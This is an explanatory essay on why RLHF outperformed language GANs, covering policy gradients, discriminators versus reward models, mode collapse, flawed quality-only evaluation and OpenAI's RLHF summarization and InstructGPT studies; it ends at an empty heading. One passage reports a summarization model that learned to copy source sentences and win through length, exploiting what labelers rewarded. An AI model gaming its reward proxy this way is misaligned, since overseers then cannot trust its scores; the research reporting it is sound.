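# Why RLHF succeeded where language GANs failed

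## What do language GANs and RLHF have in common, and where do they differ?

Generative adversarial networks for text (language GANs) and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) both train a text generator using scores from another neural network. In a language GAN, this network is a discriminator, a classifier that learns to tell human text from the generator's, while the generator learns to write text that the classifier labels as human. In RLHF, it is a reward model, which learns from people's choices between answers to give each answer a numerical score. Researchers worked on language GANs mostly between 2016 and 2020 and rarely got better text from them than from ordinary training. RLHF became a standard step in building chat assistants.

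Language GANs and RLHF both sample text, score it with a network (called the "judge" below), and use the same update formula to make high-scoring text more likely. Their different outcomes must therefore be due to what the judge learned from, how often it changes, and which generator it scores.

### Why gradients stop at a sampled word

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Given the text so far, the network outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary (50,257 of them for GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019). A sampling step draws one token at random according to those probabilities and appends it, and the network runs again on the longer text. The probability of a whole text y is the product over its tokens:

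π(y) = π(y₁) · π(y₂ | y₁) · … · π(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Ordinary likelihood training, also called maximum likelihood estimation or MLE, needs no sampling. It raises the probability the network gives to the token that came next in existing text. The usual complaint against it is exposure bias. The model only continues human text in training but continues its own in use, so small errors can accumulate over a long passage. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SeqGAN*, took this as a reason to score whole generated texts instead. Translation already had such a score in BLEU, which counts overlaps with a reference translation. Poems and chatbot replies had no comparable score, so *SeqGAN* trained a discriminator to supply one.

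The discriminator came from work on images. In *Generative Adversarial Nets*, Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) trained a generator, which turns random noise into a picture, against a discriminator, which estimates the probability that a picture came from the training data. A picture is a grid of real numbers, so it is possible to compute the direction in which a tiny change to each pixel would raise the discriminator's output. Backpropagation carries this information back through the discriminator to the generator's parameters.

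With text, the chain breaks at the random draw. If the probability of "cat" rises from 0.30 to 0.31, the drawn token either stays the same or changes to a different word, with nothing in between. The discriminator still has a gradient with respect to its input, but that gradient points to a small shift in the numbers that represent the word, and as Yu and colleagues pointed out, the dictionary probably has no token at the shifted position. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (Goodfellow, 2017) states that a GAN's generator must be differentiable, so it cannot output discrete words. It lists some ways around this: using REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning algorithm from 1992; replacing the draw with a smooth approximation such as Gumbel-softmax; or generating continuous vectors and decoding them into words.

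REINFORCE gives the right gradient direction on average but is very noisy, while the smooth approximations are less noisy but biased. SeqGAN used REINFORCE, and by the time *Language GANs Falling Short* (Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues, 2018) came out, a family of language GANs relied on reinforcement learning, while a few others avoided it.

### The policy gradient

REINFORCE is the simplest policy gradient method. "Policy" is reinforcement learning's name for whatever chooses the actions; here the policy is the text generator and each token is an action. The update follows the direction

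E[(R(y) − b) ∇ log π(y)]

where y is a text sampled from the policy, R(y) is the judge's score, b is a baseline, and ∇ log π(y) is the change in the parameters that makes y more likely. E stands for the average over many samples. The judge enters only as a number, so nothing has to flow back through it or through the random draw. In principle R could come from a person typing in scores.

If four sampled texts score 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3 and the baseline is 0.6, the differences R − b, called advantages, are 0.3, 0, 0 and −0.3. The update makes the top text more likely and the bottom one less likely, and the other two have no effect. A baseline that does not depend on the sampled text removes some of the noise without changing the update's average direction.

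Language GANs and RLHF use the same update, but the reward R comes from a discriminator in language GANs and from a reward model in RLHF. *Training Language GANs from Scratch* (de Masson d'Autume, Rosca and colleagues, 2019) writes the update in this form, with a moving average of past rewards as the baseline b. The survey *Neural Text Generation* (2018) gives SeqGAN's loss as a sum of token log-probabilities, each weighted by a reward. This amounts to likelihood training on the generator's own samples, with better samples counting for more.

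Likelihood training also fits the formula. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues show that the policy gradient becomes the ordinary likelihood gradient if R(y) is the probability of y in human text divided by its probability under the model. Nobody knows that ratio for real text, although a perfectly trained discriminator's output would be a function of it.

RLHF is also linked to GANs historically, because its early researchers chose their optimizer partly on evidence from adversarial training. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) applied RLHF to Atari games and simulated robots before anyone tried it on large language models. Their reward model kept changing while the policy trained, so they wanted an optimizer that tolerates a changing reward. They chose policy gradients and cited a 2016 paper by Ho and Ermon as evidence that these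 work in such conditions. Goodfellow's tutorial lists Ho and Ermon's paper as an application of GANs to imitation learning.

### The two training loops

SeqGAN's loop runs as follows:

1. Train the generator by likelihood on a dataset of human text.
2. Sample texts from the generator and train the discriminator to separate them from the dataset.
3. Sample new texts, score them with the discriminator and update the generator by policy gradient.
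4. Sample again from the updated generator and retrain the discriminator on these samples and an equal number of human texts.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until training converges.

In step 3, the discriminator scores only finished texts, but the update needs a value for each token. After each token, SeqGAN completes the text several times at random and uses the discriminator's average score for the completions as that token's value. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues avoided this extra sampling with a discriminator that scores every prefix of the text.

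The RLHF loop for language models took shape with Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. OpenAI's InstructGPT project, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, follows the same plan:

1. Take a pretrained language model and, in most cases, fine-tune it by likelihood on example texts or answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT). Keep a frozen copy as the reference model.
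2. Sample several answers to each prompt and have people choose the best or rank them.
3. Train the reward model on these comparisons.
4. Sample new answers, score them with the reward model, subtract a penalty for drifting from the reference model and update the policy by policy gradient.
5. Optionally, collect comparisons on the new policy's answers and go back to step 3.

About 40 contractors supplied the human labels for InstructGPT. Step 1 used roughly 13,000 prompts with example answers, step 3 used roughly 33,000 prompts with rankings, and step 4 used another 31,000 prompts without human labels.

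The contrast people often draw between RLHF's frozen judge and a GAN's co-trained judge, which keeps learning from the generator's new output, is real but one of degree. Christiano and colleagues updated their reward model throughout training. Ziegler and colleagues trained the reward model once in one version, and in another retrained it 19 more times while the policy worked through two million sampled texts. Ouyang and colleagues took most of their comparisons from the supervised models and only some from policies that had already been through reinforcement learning. RLHF tends toward the frozen end because a person has to make each new comparison for a reward model, whereas the training program can label new texts for a discriminator automatically, since it knows which ones it has just generated.

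### What each judge learns

The discriminator D outputs a probability that a text is human. Its training minimizes the cross-entropy loss

L(D) = −E[log D(y)] − E[log(1 − D(y′))]

with y drawn from the human dataset and y′ from the generator. If D gives a human text a probability of 0.9, that text adds about 0.1 to the loss; at a probability of 0.1 it adds 2.3. Confident mistakes are expensive.

A reward model r has no such absolute target. Ziegler and colleagues found in early experiments that people struggled to give consistent numerical grades, and that comparisons were almost as useful. To turn comparisons into scores, RLHF uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. For a prompt x with a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, the model's probability for the person's choice is

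P(y⁺ beats y⁻) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. Christiano and colleagues compare it to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' points predicts who wins. The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, averaged over the comparisons:

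L(r) = −E[log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))]

Ziegler and colleagues had people pick the best of four texts and used the four-way version of the same loss. Ouyang and colleagues had people rank four to nine answers, which gave 6 to 36 pairs per ranking.

The reward model's loss depends only on the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score does not change it. For this reason, Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that the example answers written by contractors averaged zero.

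A GAN discriminator and an RLHF reward model are trained with nearly the same loss, since both fit a binary classifier by cross-entropy. The discriminator's labels record whether a human or a model wrote each text, while the reward model's labels record which of two texts a person preferred, and typically a model wrote both.

### The RLHF objective

SeqGAN's generator maximizes the discriminator's expected score and nothing else. The policy in RLHF maximizes

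E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ ρ)

where ρ is the reference model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y | x) / ρ(y | x)) over the policy's own answers. It is zero when the policy and the reference model are identical, and it grows as the policy puts more probability on answers that the reference model found unlikely. The coefficient β sets the price of moving away. In practice the training program subtracts β log(π(y | x) / ρ(y | x)) from the reward of each answer, so an answer that the policy now produces with ten times its original probability loses about 2.3β. The result takes the place of R(y) in the policy gradient.

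InstructGPT's main version adds another term to the objective, the ordinary likelihood of pretraining text, to limit drops in performance on standard language benchmarks. Without that term, the objective has an exact solution, and *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) argues that optimizing it amounts to Bayesian inference with the reference model as the prior.

Both OpenAI projects optimized this objective with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a policy gradient method from 2017. PPO takes several update steps on each batch of samples. It clips the objective to remove any gain from moving a token's probability far from its value when the batch was sampled. Its baseline is the expected reward, which an additional network predicts. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, drops that network. It samples several answers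 to each prompt and uses their mean reward as the baseline.

### Five differences that arrived together

The table compares SeqGAN with the RLHF systems of 2019 and 2022. The last column shows how each difference might explain RLHF's better results.

| Difference | Language GAN | RLHF | Why it might matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Human or generated | Which answer a person prefers | A preference concerns quality, while origin concerns only resemblance |
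| Frozen or co-trained judge | Co-trained, with new samples every round | Frozen while the policy trains, or retrained at intervals | A fixed target is easier to optimize |
| Starting model | Random weights, then likelihood training on the task's own dataset | A general model pretrained on web text, usually with fine-tuning on top | Good samples give the judge something to reward |
| KL penalty | None | A cost on distance from the reference model | The policy stays near fluent text |
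| Scale | A small recurrent network; one common dataset has 300,000 sentences | 774 million parameters for Ziegler and colleagues, up to 175 billion for Ouyang and colleagues | Larger models may simply train better |

Some of the contrasts in these rows are less sharp than they look. SeqGAN's generator had a form of pretraining, but only on the same small dataset it then had to imitate. Language GANs had no KL penalty, but de Masson d'Autume and colleagues observe that practitioners kept the adversarial phase short and often used small learning rates, which also held the generator close to its starting point. The optimizer also changed, from plain REINFORCE to PPO.

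Goodfellow and colleagues introduced GANs in June 2014. Yu and colleagues released SeqGAN as a preprint in September 2016 and published it at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence in February 2017. Christiano and colleagues applied RLHF to games and robots in June 2017, and Ziegler and colleagues applied it to a large pretrained language model in September 2019. The Ziegler system differed from SeqGAN in every row of the table. It used human comparisons, a reward model that changed seldom or never, GPT-2 as the starting point, a KL penalty, and 774 million parameters. We therefore can't tell from the history alone which differences made RLHF succeed, and finding out requires experiments that change one of them while holding the others fixed.

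## How did language GANs fail?

Researchers built language GANs mainly to fix exposure bias, the mismatch between training, when a model continues human text, and generation, when it continues its own. A language GAN removes this mismatch because its generator learns from text it wrote itself.

The discriminator in a language GAN could give every sample almost the same score, which left the generator with nothing to learn from. Adversarial training also reduced the variety of the output, but this went largely unnoticed for about two years because the usual tests measured only quality.

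### SeqGAN's successors

The models that followed SeqGAN each changed part of its training loop. RankGAN trained its discriminator to rank texts instead of classifying them, and LeakGAN gave the generator access to the discriminator's internal state. Other groups avoided the policy gradient. In *Adversarial Generation of Natural Language* (2017), the discriminator receives the generator's whole probability distribution over words at each position, so gradients can pass directly from the discriminator to the generator. The model's samples ranged from "An opposition was growing in China" to "It has his everyone on a blame". RelGAN (2019) used the Gumbel-softmax approximation and a generator with a more elaborate memory. Most of these models still began with likelihood training on the task's own dataset.

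### The vanishing reward signal

Goodfellow and colleagues showed in 2014 that, for a given generator π, the best possible discriminator outputs

D*(y) = p(y) / (p(y) + π(y))

where p(y) is the probability of the text y in human writing. A text that is equally likely to come from either source scores 0.5. Early in training, a generator without pretraining writes strings like "March labour leave theft afterwards coach 1990 importance issues", a sample that de Masson d'Autume and colleagues printed. Nobody writes like that, so p(y) is practically zero, and a good discriminator gives this sample and all the others a score close to zero.

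If four samples score 0.001, 0.001, 0.002 and 0.001, their mean is 0.00125 and their advantages are −0.00025, −0.00025, 0.00075 and −0.00025. The largest advantage in the earlier example, where scores ranged from 0.3 to 0.9, was 0.3, or 400 times as large. The generator therefore hardly changes, and the tiny differences in score may reflect accidents of the discriminator's training rather than better text.

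One remedy is to use the logarithm of the score as the reward. The same four samples then have advantages of about −0.17, −0.17, 0.52 and −0.17, which are large enough to learn from. But the logarithm magnifies accidental differences as much as meaningful ones.

Arjovsky and Bottou (2017) developed the theory behind this problem in work on images, *Towards principled methods for training generative adversarial networks*. As the course notes *GAN3 blog* (2021) state their theorem, if real and generated outputs lie in two regions that don't overlap, there is a smooth discriminator that classifies everything correctly and has a gradient of zero at every real and generated point. An image generator trained through such a discriminator would get no information about how to improve. *A Chronological Survey of Theoretical Advancements in Generative Adversarial Networks* (2023) adds that the logarithmic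 loss avoids the vanishing gradient but makes the updates highly unstable. According to another survey, *Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018), it also leads to mode collapse.

The theorem does not apply exactly to text. A language model gives every possible string a nonzero probability, so the two regions always overlap a little. Policy gradient methods also do not use the discriminator's gradient with respect to its input. But they still need differences between scores, and there are almost no differences when the discriminator scores every generated text near zero.

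Semeniuta, Severyn and Gelly (2018), in *On Accurate Evaluation of GANs for Language Generation*, found that most GANs that sample discrete words barely got beyond random output unless likelihood training came first. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues expected this failure when the discriminator judges only complete sentences, which was one of their reasons for scoring every prefix of a sentence.

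However, the vanishing signal does not explain what went wrong after likelihood training. *The Detection of Distributional Discrepancy for Text Generation* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2019) trained a discriminator to convergence against each of the pretrained generators of SeqGAN and RelGAN, using a set of image captions and a set of news sentences. The discriminators classified only 71% to 82% of the texts correctly. For SeqGAN on news, the average score was about 0.7 for human sentences and 0.3 for generated ones.

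Chen and colleagues then updated SeqGAN's generator with those scores and trained a fresh discriminator. They measured the gap between human and generated text as the discriminator's accuracy minus its error rate. With a perfect discriminator, this gap would be 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. The measured gap grew from 0.42 to between 0.45 and 0.55 on captions, and from 0.57 to between 0.67 and 0.68 on news. Updating only on samples from a chosen range of scores never brought the gap below its starting value. A cruder measure, the difference between the average scores of human and generated text, fell slightly on news in some runs, from 0.47 to 0.44 at best.

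The same paper tracked complete GAN training on captions with a "third-party" discriminator, a new copy of the GAN's own discriminator trained from scratch on each round's output. For both SeqGAN and RelGAN, the gap did not shrink over the adversarial rounds.

The captions that Chen and colleagues printed suggest one reason why the scores did not help. "Two dirty dog standing in front of a car" scored at least 0.9, while "an airplane flying over an airport terminal" scored at most 0.1. Many of the low-scoring captions are ordinary sentences, although the paper calls the high-scoring ones obviously better. Under the formula for D*, a stock sentence gets a low score if the generator writes it more often than people do, however good the sentence is.

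### Mode collapse

When the discriminator is held fixed, the generator's objective is its expected score, the sum of π(y)R(y) over all texts y. This sum is largest when the generator puts all its probability on the text with the highest score. If one text scores 0.61 and a thousand others score 0.60, the best policy is to write the first one every time. The objective doesn't penalize the generator for never writing the others, because R scores each text on its own.

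Retraining the discriminator only partly corrects this. For example, a generator might write perfect sentences about sport and none about politics, when human sentences are split evenly between the two. The best discriminator gives each sport sentence a score of 0.5 / (0.5 + 1), or one third, and would give a politics sentence a score close to 1. But the policy gradient uses only the scores of texts the generator has sampled. Every sample is about sport and scores one third, so every advantage is zero and the generator doesn't change.

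Likelihood training handles this case well because the politics sentences are in the dataset. If the model gives politics a probability of 0.001, the topic alone adds about 6.9 to the loss on each of those sentences, compared with 0.7 at the correct probability of one half. The model has to spread its probability over everything people wrote, even if some of that probability then falls on poor text.

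Caccia and colleagues measured the loss of variety using their generator's entropy, which is higher when its probabilities are more spread out. Entropy dropped sharply as soon as they switched from likelihood training to adversarial updates. They also found that most of the code released with earlier GAN papers was prone to extreme mode collapse, which made the published results hard to reproduce.

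### Why quality-only tests misled researchers

Yu and colleagues tested SeqGAN on artificial data from an "oracle", a small recurrent network with random weights. Because the oracle's probabilities are known exactly, they could score generated sequences by their negative log-likelihood (NLL) under the oracle, where lower is better. For real text, they used BLEU against a whole corpus, which measures how many of a sample's short word sequences also occur in the corpus. A generator could do very well on the first test by repeating one likely sequence, and get a perfect score on the second by repeating one good sentence. Several successors adopted the same tests, and Caccia and colleagues counted only one early paper that evaluated anything besides quality.

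A likelihood-trained model can trade variety for quality too, without further training. At each step, the sampler raises the token probabilities to the power 1/α, where α is the temperature, and rescales them to sum to one. At α = 0.5, probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 become about 0.69 and 0.31, and as α approaches zero, the model always picks its top token. Lower temperatures make unlikely words rarer, and these are often the words that ruin a sentence.

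Caccia and colleagues lowered the temperature of an ordinary likelihood-trained model and set its oracle NLL beside the figures from the GAN papers:

| Model | Oracle NLL (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| MLE, temperature 1.0 | 9.40 |
| SeqGAN | 8.74 |
| RankGAN | 8.25 |
| LeakGAN | 7.04 |
| IRL-GAN | 6.91 |
| MLE, temperature 0.4 | 5.50 |
| MLE, temperature 0.001 | 4.58 |

Each GAN appeared to improve on a likelihood-trained model sampled at temperature 1.0, but the same model sampled at temperature 0.4 beat all of the GANs. GAN training reduces entropy, which in effect lowers the generator's temperature, so researchers had been comparing sharpened generators with an unsharpened baseline. The best score in the table belongs to a model that only repeats a single sequence.

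To compare models fairly, Caccia and colleagues proposed a temperature sweep. They sampled from each model at many temperatures and plotted its quality against its diversity as a curve. If one model's curve lies on the better side of another's along its whole length, that model is better at any level of diversity a user might want.

They also favored the GAN in the comparison. Their version, RL-GAN, had optional improvements from several earlier papers, including LeakGAN's leaked state, rewards at every step, a learned baseline, an entropy bonus and alternating rounds of likelihood training. They tried 300 configurations of it on each dataset. For the likelihood-trained model, they used the same code with the adversarial part switched off and tried one sixth as many configurations.

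RL-GAN did better than the official SeqGAN and LeakGAN code, but likelihood training beat RL-GAN everywhere on the quality-diversity plot, on both artificial data and news. The best RL-GAN configurations had the smallest learning rates and a lot of likelihood pretraining. Only Cooperative Training matched likelihood training, and only on the artificial data. This method avoids reinforcement learning and has an objective close to likelihood.

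On news text, LeakGAN reached a BLEU score of 0.27 for five-word sequences. Its Self-BLEU, which measures how much its samples overlap with one another, was 0.51, and lower scores mean more variety. A likelihood-trained model at temperature 0.8 did better on both, with a BLEU of 0.32 and a Self-BLEU of 0.41.

The LeakGAN paper had suggested raising the temperature during training to keep more variety. Caccia and colleagues trained 30 GANs that differed only in this setting and found that generators trained at higher temperatures adapted by sharpening their own probabilities, which left them with less variety when sampled normally.

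These results also weakened the case for using GANs to fix exposure bias. If exposure bias were the main cause of poor text, likelihood training should do worst on long sentences, where errors can accumulate. But it still beat the GANs on news sentences of up to about 50 words, and Caccia and colleagues concluded that adversarial training had caused more problems than exposure bias. Chen and colleagues cite a 2019 attempt by He and colleagues to measure exposure bias, which found either a 3% loss in performance or no difference.

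### A second comparison, with human raters

Semeniuta and colleagues independently compared models on about 600,000 short English sentences. Almost every model used a one-layer recurrent network as its generator. For each model, they tried up to 100 settings, then retrained it with the best one seven times to see how much the results varied by chance.

The main measure was the Fréchet distance. A separate network turns each sentence into a vector, and the measure compares the mean and covariance of the human vectors with those of the generated ones. The distance increases when sentences are poor or topics are missing. The evaluation also used two language model scores. For the forward score, a language model trained on human text scores the samples, which tests their quality. For the reverse score, a language model trained on the samples scores human text, and it does badly if the samples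 leave things out. People also rated 200 samples from each model on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Measure | Language model | SeqGAN, plain REINFORCE | SeqGAN with random completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fréchet distance (lower is better) | 0.273 | 0.316 | 0.348 |
| Forward score (lower is better) | 28.7 | 27.1 | 61.7 |
| Reverse score (lower is better) | 80.3 | 94.6 | 106.6 |
| Human rating (higher is better) | 3.37 | 3.49 | 2.78 |

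Plain REINFORCE with one reward per sentence scored slightly better than the language model on the forward score and the human rating, although the gap between the ratings is smaller than the spread between runs. It did worse on the reverse score and the Fréchet distance. Semeniuta and colleagues read this as better precision but much worse recall, meaning that the samples were good but covered less of the data. Human raters could not have noticed the missing coverage, because they usually judge one sentence at a time, and a model that produced only a few excellent sentences would get top marks.

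BLEU was even less reliable. One GAN without discrete sampling scored 0.197 on BLEU, close to the language model's 0.204, but it produced lines such as "a little girl is wearing dogss", and its Fréchet distance was more than five times the language model's. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues later found a similar flaw using a simple model that only counts five-word sequences. It almost matched real text on BLEU, although its sentences made little sense.

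Semeniuta and colleagues did not find the language model clearly better than the best SeqGAN variant, and they acknowledged that their hyperparameter search might have missed a well-behaved GAN. Their strongest evidence against GAN training was that, when they selected models by Fréchet distance, the best GANs had the lowest generator learning rate after pretraining, which in effect meant no GAN training.

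### ScratchGAN

If the best GANs barely changed during adversarial training, their performance may have come entirely from likelihood pretraining. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues tested adversarial training alone with ScratchGAN, which got the strongest result of the period without likelihood pretraining. It did use outside knowledge from GloVe, a set of pretrained word vectors.

ScratchGAN's recurrent discriminator outputs a probability D after every token, and the reward for that token is 2D − 1, which lies between −1 and 1. Each token's update uses the sum of its own reward and later ones, with distant rewards counting for less. ScratchGAN also relied on large batches (512 sentences for news and 768 for Wikipedia text) and several kinds of regularization that kept the discriminator from memorizing its training data. The larger batches helped most because they average out much of REINFORCE's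 noise.

On news, ScratchGAN reached a Fréchet distance of 0.015, while a model in the style of SeqGAN without pretraining reached 0.084. These figures are not comparable with Semeniuta's, which use a different sentence encoder. Training was also stable. Across 50 random seeds with the best settings, the distance averaged 0.018 with a standard deviation of 0.0008, and no run diverged or collapsed.

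The comparison with likelihood training was closer to a draw. ScratchGAN had a slightly better Fréchet distance on both datasets, while the likelihood-trained model's samples looked more diverse on the language model scores. The largest gap was in perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next word of human text. On news, the likelihood-trained model had a perplexity of 42, meaning it was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 42 equally likely words. ScratchGAN had a perplexity of 154, and random output had 5,725. The researchers chose ScratchGAN's checkpoints by Fréchet distance and the likelihood-trained model by perplexity, and each model did better on the measure used to select it.

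ScratchGAN showed that a language GAN could learn without likelihood pretraining and without total collapse, at least with small recurrent networks, but it needed careful tuning. Many other changes to the training made no difference or failed, including using several discriminators at once, training against older discriminators, updating the discriminator five times for every generator update, and using a curriculum that began with a weaker discriminator. The resulting model was roughly as good as one trained with ordinary likelihood training.

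### Does likelihood training already suffice?

A language GAN may at best match a model trained to give human text a high likelihood. Alvarez-Melis, Garg and Kalai (2022) argued in *Why GANs are overkill for NLP* that, for language models, this goal is nearly the same as making text hard to tell from human text.

Take a classifier f that outputs a number between 0 and 1, with high values for text it considers generated. Its advantage a is its average output on generated text minus its average output on the human training text. With averages of 0.7 and 0.3, a is 0.4. Now build a new model that makes suspicious texts less likely:

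π′(y) = π(y) · exp(−a f(y)) / Z

where Z rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues prove that the new model's average loss on the training text is lower by at least a²/2, which is 0.08 here. Any classifier that can tell the two kinds of text apart is therefore also a recipe for raising the likelihood. They prove a converse as well: under a mild condition, a model with higher likelihood yields a classifier that separates the old model's output from the training text.

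In the simplest case, a model draws each word independently. One could train it by generating text, noticing that "the" is too rare, raising its probability and repeating. If this procedure converges, it ends at the word frequencies of the training text, which one could have found by counting. More generally, for models whose log-probability is a weighted sum of fixed features, the gradient of the likelihood objective is the list of the features' advantages. When the gradient reaches zero, no single feature distinguishes the model's text from human text.

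For whole texts, Z is a sum over every possible string, which nobody can compute. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues avoid this sum by using a classifier for single tokens. Given the start of a human text, the classifier must tell the real next token from one that the model proposes. If its advantage averages b over N positions, the same correction lowers the loss by at least Nb²/2. Z is now a sum over only the vocabulary. The step is repeated until no useful classifier is found, and the number of repetitions grows only polynomially with the precision required.

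The argument rests on several assumptions:

- The generator must be about as powerful as the classifier, so that it can absorb what the classifier has found. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues illustrate the alternative with a model of human ages that may only choose a maximum and spread its probability evenly below it. Likelihood forces the maximum up to 119, the age of the oldest living person at the time, and about 17% of the simulated population is then over 100. A lower maximum would look far more realistic.
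- The likelihood must be easy to compute. This is true for text that a model writes token by token but much less so for large images, which helps explain why GANs did well there.
- The efficient version only compares next tokens after human text. It therefore does not test directly how a model continues its own mistakes, which is what exposure bias is about. A model with perfect next-token probabilities would make no such mistakes, but real models are imperfect.

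In the NeurIPS version of their paper, *Are GANs overkill for NLP?*, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues also tried the correction on a trained SeqGAN. They used its discriminator to adjust the generator's next-token probabilities directly, and the likelihood improved by at least as much as the theory predicts. This small check suggests the discriminator held useful information, which fits the accuracies Chen and colleagues measured. The policy gradient may have been a poor way to pass that information to the generator.

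Alvarez-Melis and colleagues noted that likelihood does not always track how good samples look to people, and they did not claim that it is always the better objective. Their equivalence holds for judges that compare generated text with existing human text. It does not limit a judge that has another source of information, such as people's choices between two answers.

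## What did RLHF achieve, and was it judged by the same test?

In three OpenAI studies from 2019 to 2022, people preferred text from models trained with RLHF to text from supervised models, usually by a wide margin. But the RLHF models faced a less demanding test than language GANs had, because they had to give one good answer to a prompt rather than reproduce the full variety of human text.

### Three studies by OpenAI

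Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2 to continue stories in a given style and to summarize articles. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) repeated the summarization work with larger models and closer supervision of the labelers. Ouyang and colleagues then applied the method to the wide range of instructions that OpenAI's customers sent to its models.

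| Study | Model size (parameters) | Human judgments | Compared with | Win rate of the RLHF model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, style | 774 million | 5,000 choices of the best of four | The same model before RLHF | 88% (positive tone), 86% (vivid description) |
| Ziegler and colleagues, summaries | 774 million | 60,000 choices per dataset | A supervised model of the same size | 97% (Reddit posts), 80% (news) |
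| Stiennon and colleagues | 1.3 and 6.7 billion | 64,832 choices between two summaries | Summaries written by people | 61% for the 1.3-billion model |
| Ouyang and colleagues | 1.3, 6 and 175 billion | Rankings of 4 to 9 answers to each of 33,000 prompts | The 175-billion supervised model | 73% |

Ouyang and colleagues do not give a total number of pairs, but the rankings imply somewhere between 200,000 and 1.2 million, less any ties.

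In the style tasks, the model read 32 to 64 tokens from a book and wrote 24 more. Labelers chose the most "positive and happy" continuation in one task and the most "vividly descriptive" in the other. Models trained on 20,000 choices did no better than those trained on 5,000. In the first task, labelers preferred the model trained on human choices to the original model 88% of the time, but this is less impressive than it looks because the original model wasn't prompted to write a cheerful continuation. In a harder comparison, they preferred it 77% of the time to a policy trained by reinforcement learning to score well on a classifier of positive Amazon reviews.

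The summarization results looked stronger but were more doubtful. Labelers preferred the RLHF model's summaries even to human-written ones, 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% for news. Yet the model lost to a program that copied the first three sentences of the text, winning only 45% of comparisons on Reddit and 40% on news. The model had also mostly learned to copy, using whole sentences from the text 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news.

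Copying did keep the summaries accurate. When the researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset, 26 of the RLHF model's Reddit summaries and 29 of its news summaries contained only statements that the source supported, compared with 8 and 19 for the supervised model. But Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labelers looked for copied sentences because this was a quick way to check accuracy. On Reddit summaries, the labelers and researchers chose the same best summary out of four only 46% of the time. The researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time, and guessing would give 25%. Labelers from the same company supplied both the training data and the final evaluation, so high win rates showed that the model had learned what these labelers rewarded, which was not quite what the researchers wanted.

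To fix this, Stiennon and colleagues gave labelers detailed instructions and regular feedback, and answered their questions in a shared chat room. On a sample of two-way comparisons, labelers then agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with one another (73%). The researchers trained their models only on Reddit posts, where copying sentences makes a poor summary.

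With these changes, labelers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times as large. The 6.7-billion-parameter RLHF model beat the human-written summaries about 70% of the time, partly because its summaries were longer. Correcting for length lowered this to about 65%. Length also explained about a third of its lead over the supervised model of the same size. When labelers graded summaries from 1 to 7, they gave the top grade to 45% of the 6.7-billion-parameter RLHF model's summaries, compared with 20% of the supervised model's and 23% of the human-written ones.

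Researchers tested InstructGPT on prompts from customers whose data they had kept out of training. Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3, the pretrained model it started from, 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples to put it in an instruction-following mode. They even preferred the smallest InstructGPT model to a GPT-3 more than 100 times its size. Labelers who had produced no training data had similar preferences. In tasks where the answer should use only information from the prompt, InstructGPT models also made things up less often than GPT-3 (21% of the time compared with 41%).

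### Matching human text and pleasing a reader

A language GAN is supposed to match a distribution. If people write three kinds of summary equally often, the generator should write each kind a third of the time. The three RLHF studies measured a win rate instead:

W(π) = E[w(x, y)]

where x is a prompt, y is the policy's answer, and w(x, y) is the probability that a labeler prefers y to the baseline's answer. The average runs over prompts and over the policy's own answers.

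Suppose the three kinds of summary beat the baseline 70%, 68% and 50% of the time. A model that matches human writers wins 63% of its comparisons, while a model that writes the first kind 98% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time wins 70%. The matching model does better on the likelihood test, with an average loss of 1.10 on the human summaries compared with 3.08 for the concentrated model. The concentrated model's loss is higher because it gives a probability of only 1% to each of the other two kinds, which make up two thirds of what people write.

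A policy gets its highest win rate by always giving its best answer. The same behavior counted as mode collapse in a language GAN, but it is what a user wants from a model that summarizes a post once.

A perfect language GAN would therefore do poorly in these studies. Its summaries would have exactly the same distribution as the human ones, so labelers would prefer them only half the time. A win rate far from 50% against human text is evidence that a model does not match that text's distribution. Labelers preferred the Reddit summaries from Ziegler and colleagues' RLHF model to human ones 96% of the time, so someone who always guessed that the preferred summary was the model's would be right 96% of the time, and a discriminator could easily have told the two apart.

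Matching human text is also a doubtful goal when the human text is poor. Stiennon and colleagues found that labelers rated the first three sentences of a news article above the reference summary, at 6.23 against 5.54 on the 7-point scale. They examined 20 cases where the gap was especially large. In 13 of them, the reference left out a key point, often because the news site had written it for readers who had already seen the headline. In 10, the reference contained information that was not in the article. A model that imitated these references perfectly would reproduce both faults. Likelihood training also gives a made-up fact no more weight than an unusual synonym, although readers care far more about the made-up fact.

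### Where the two tests disagree

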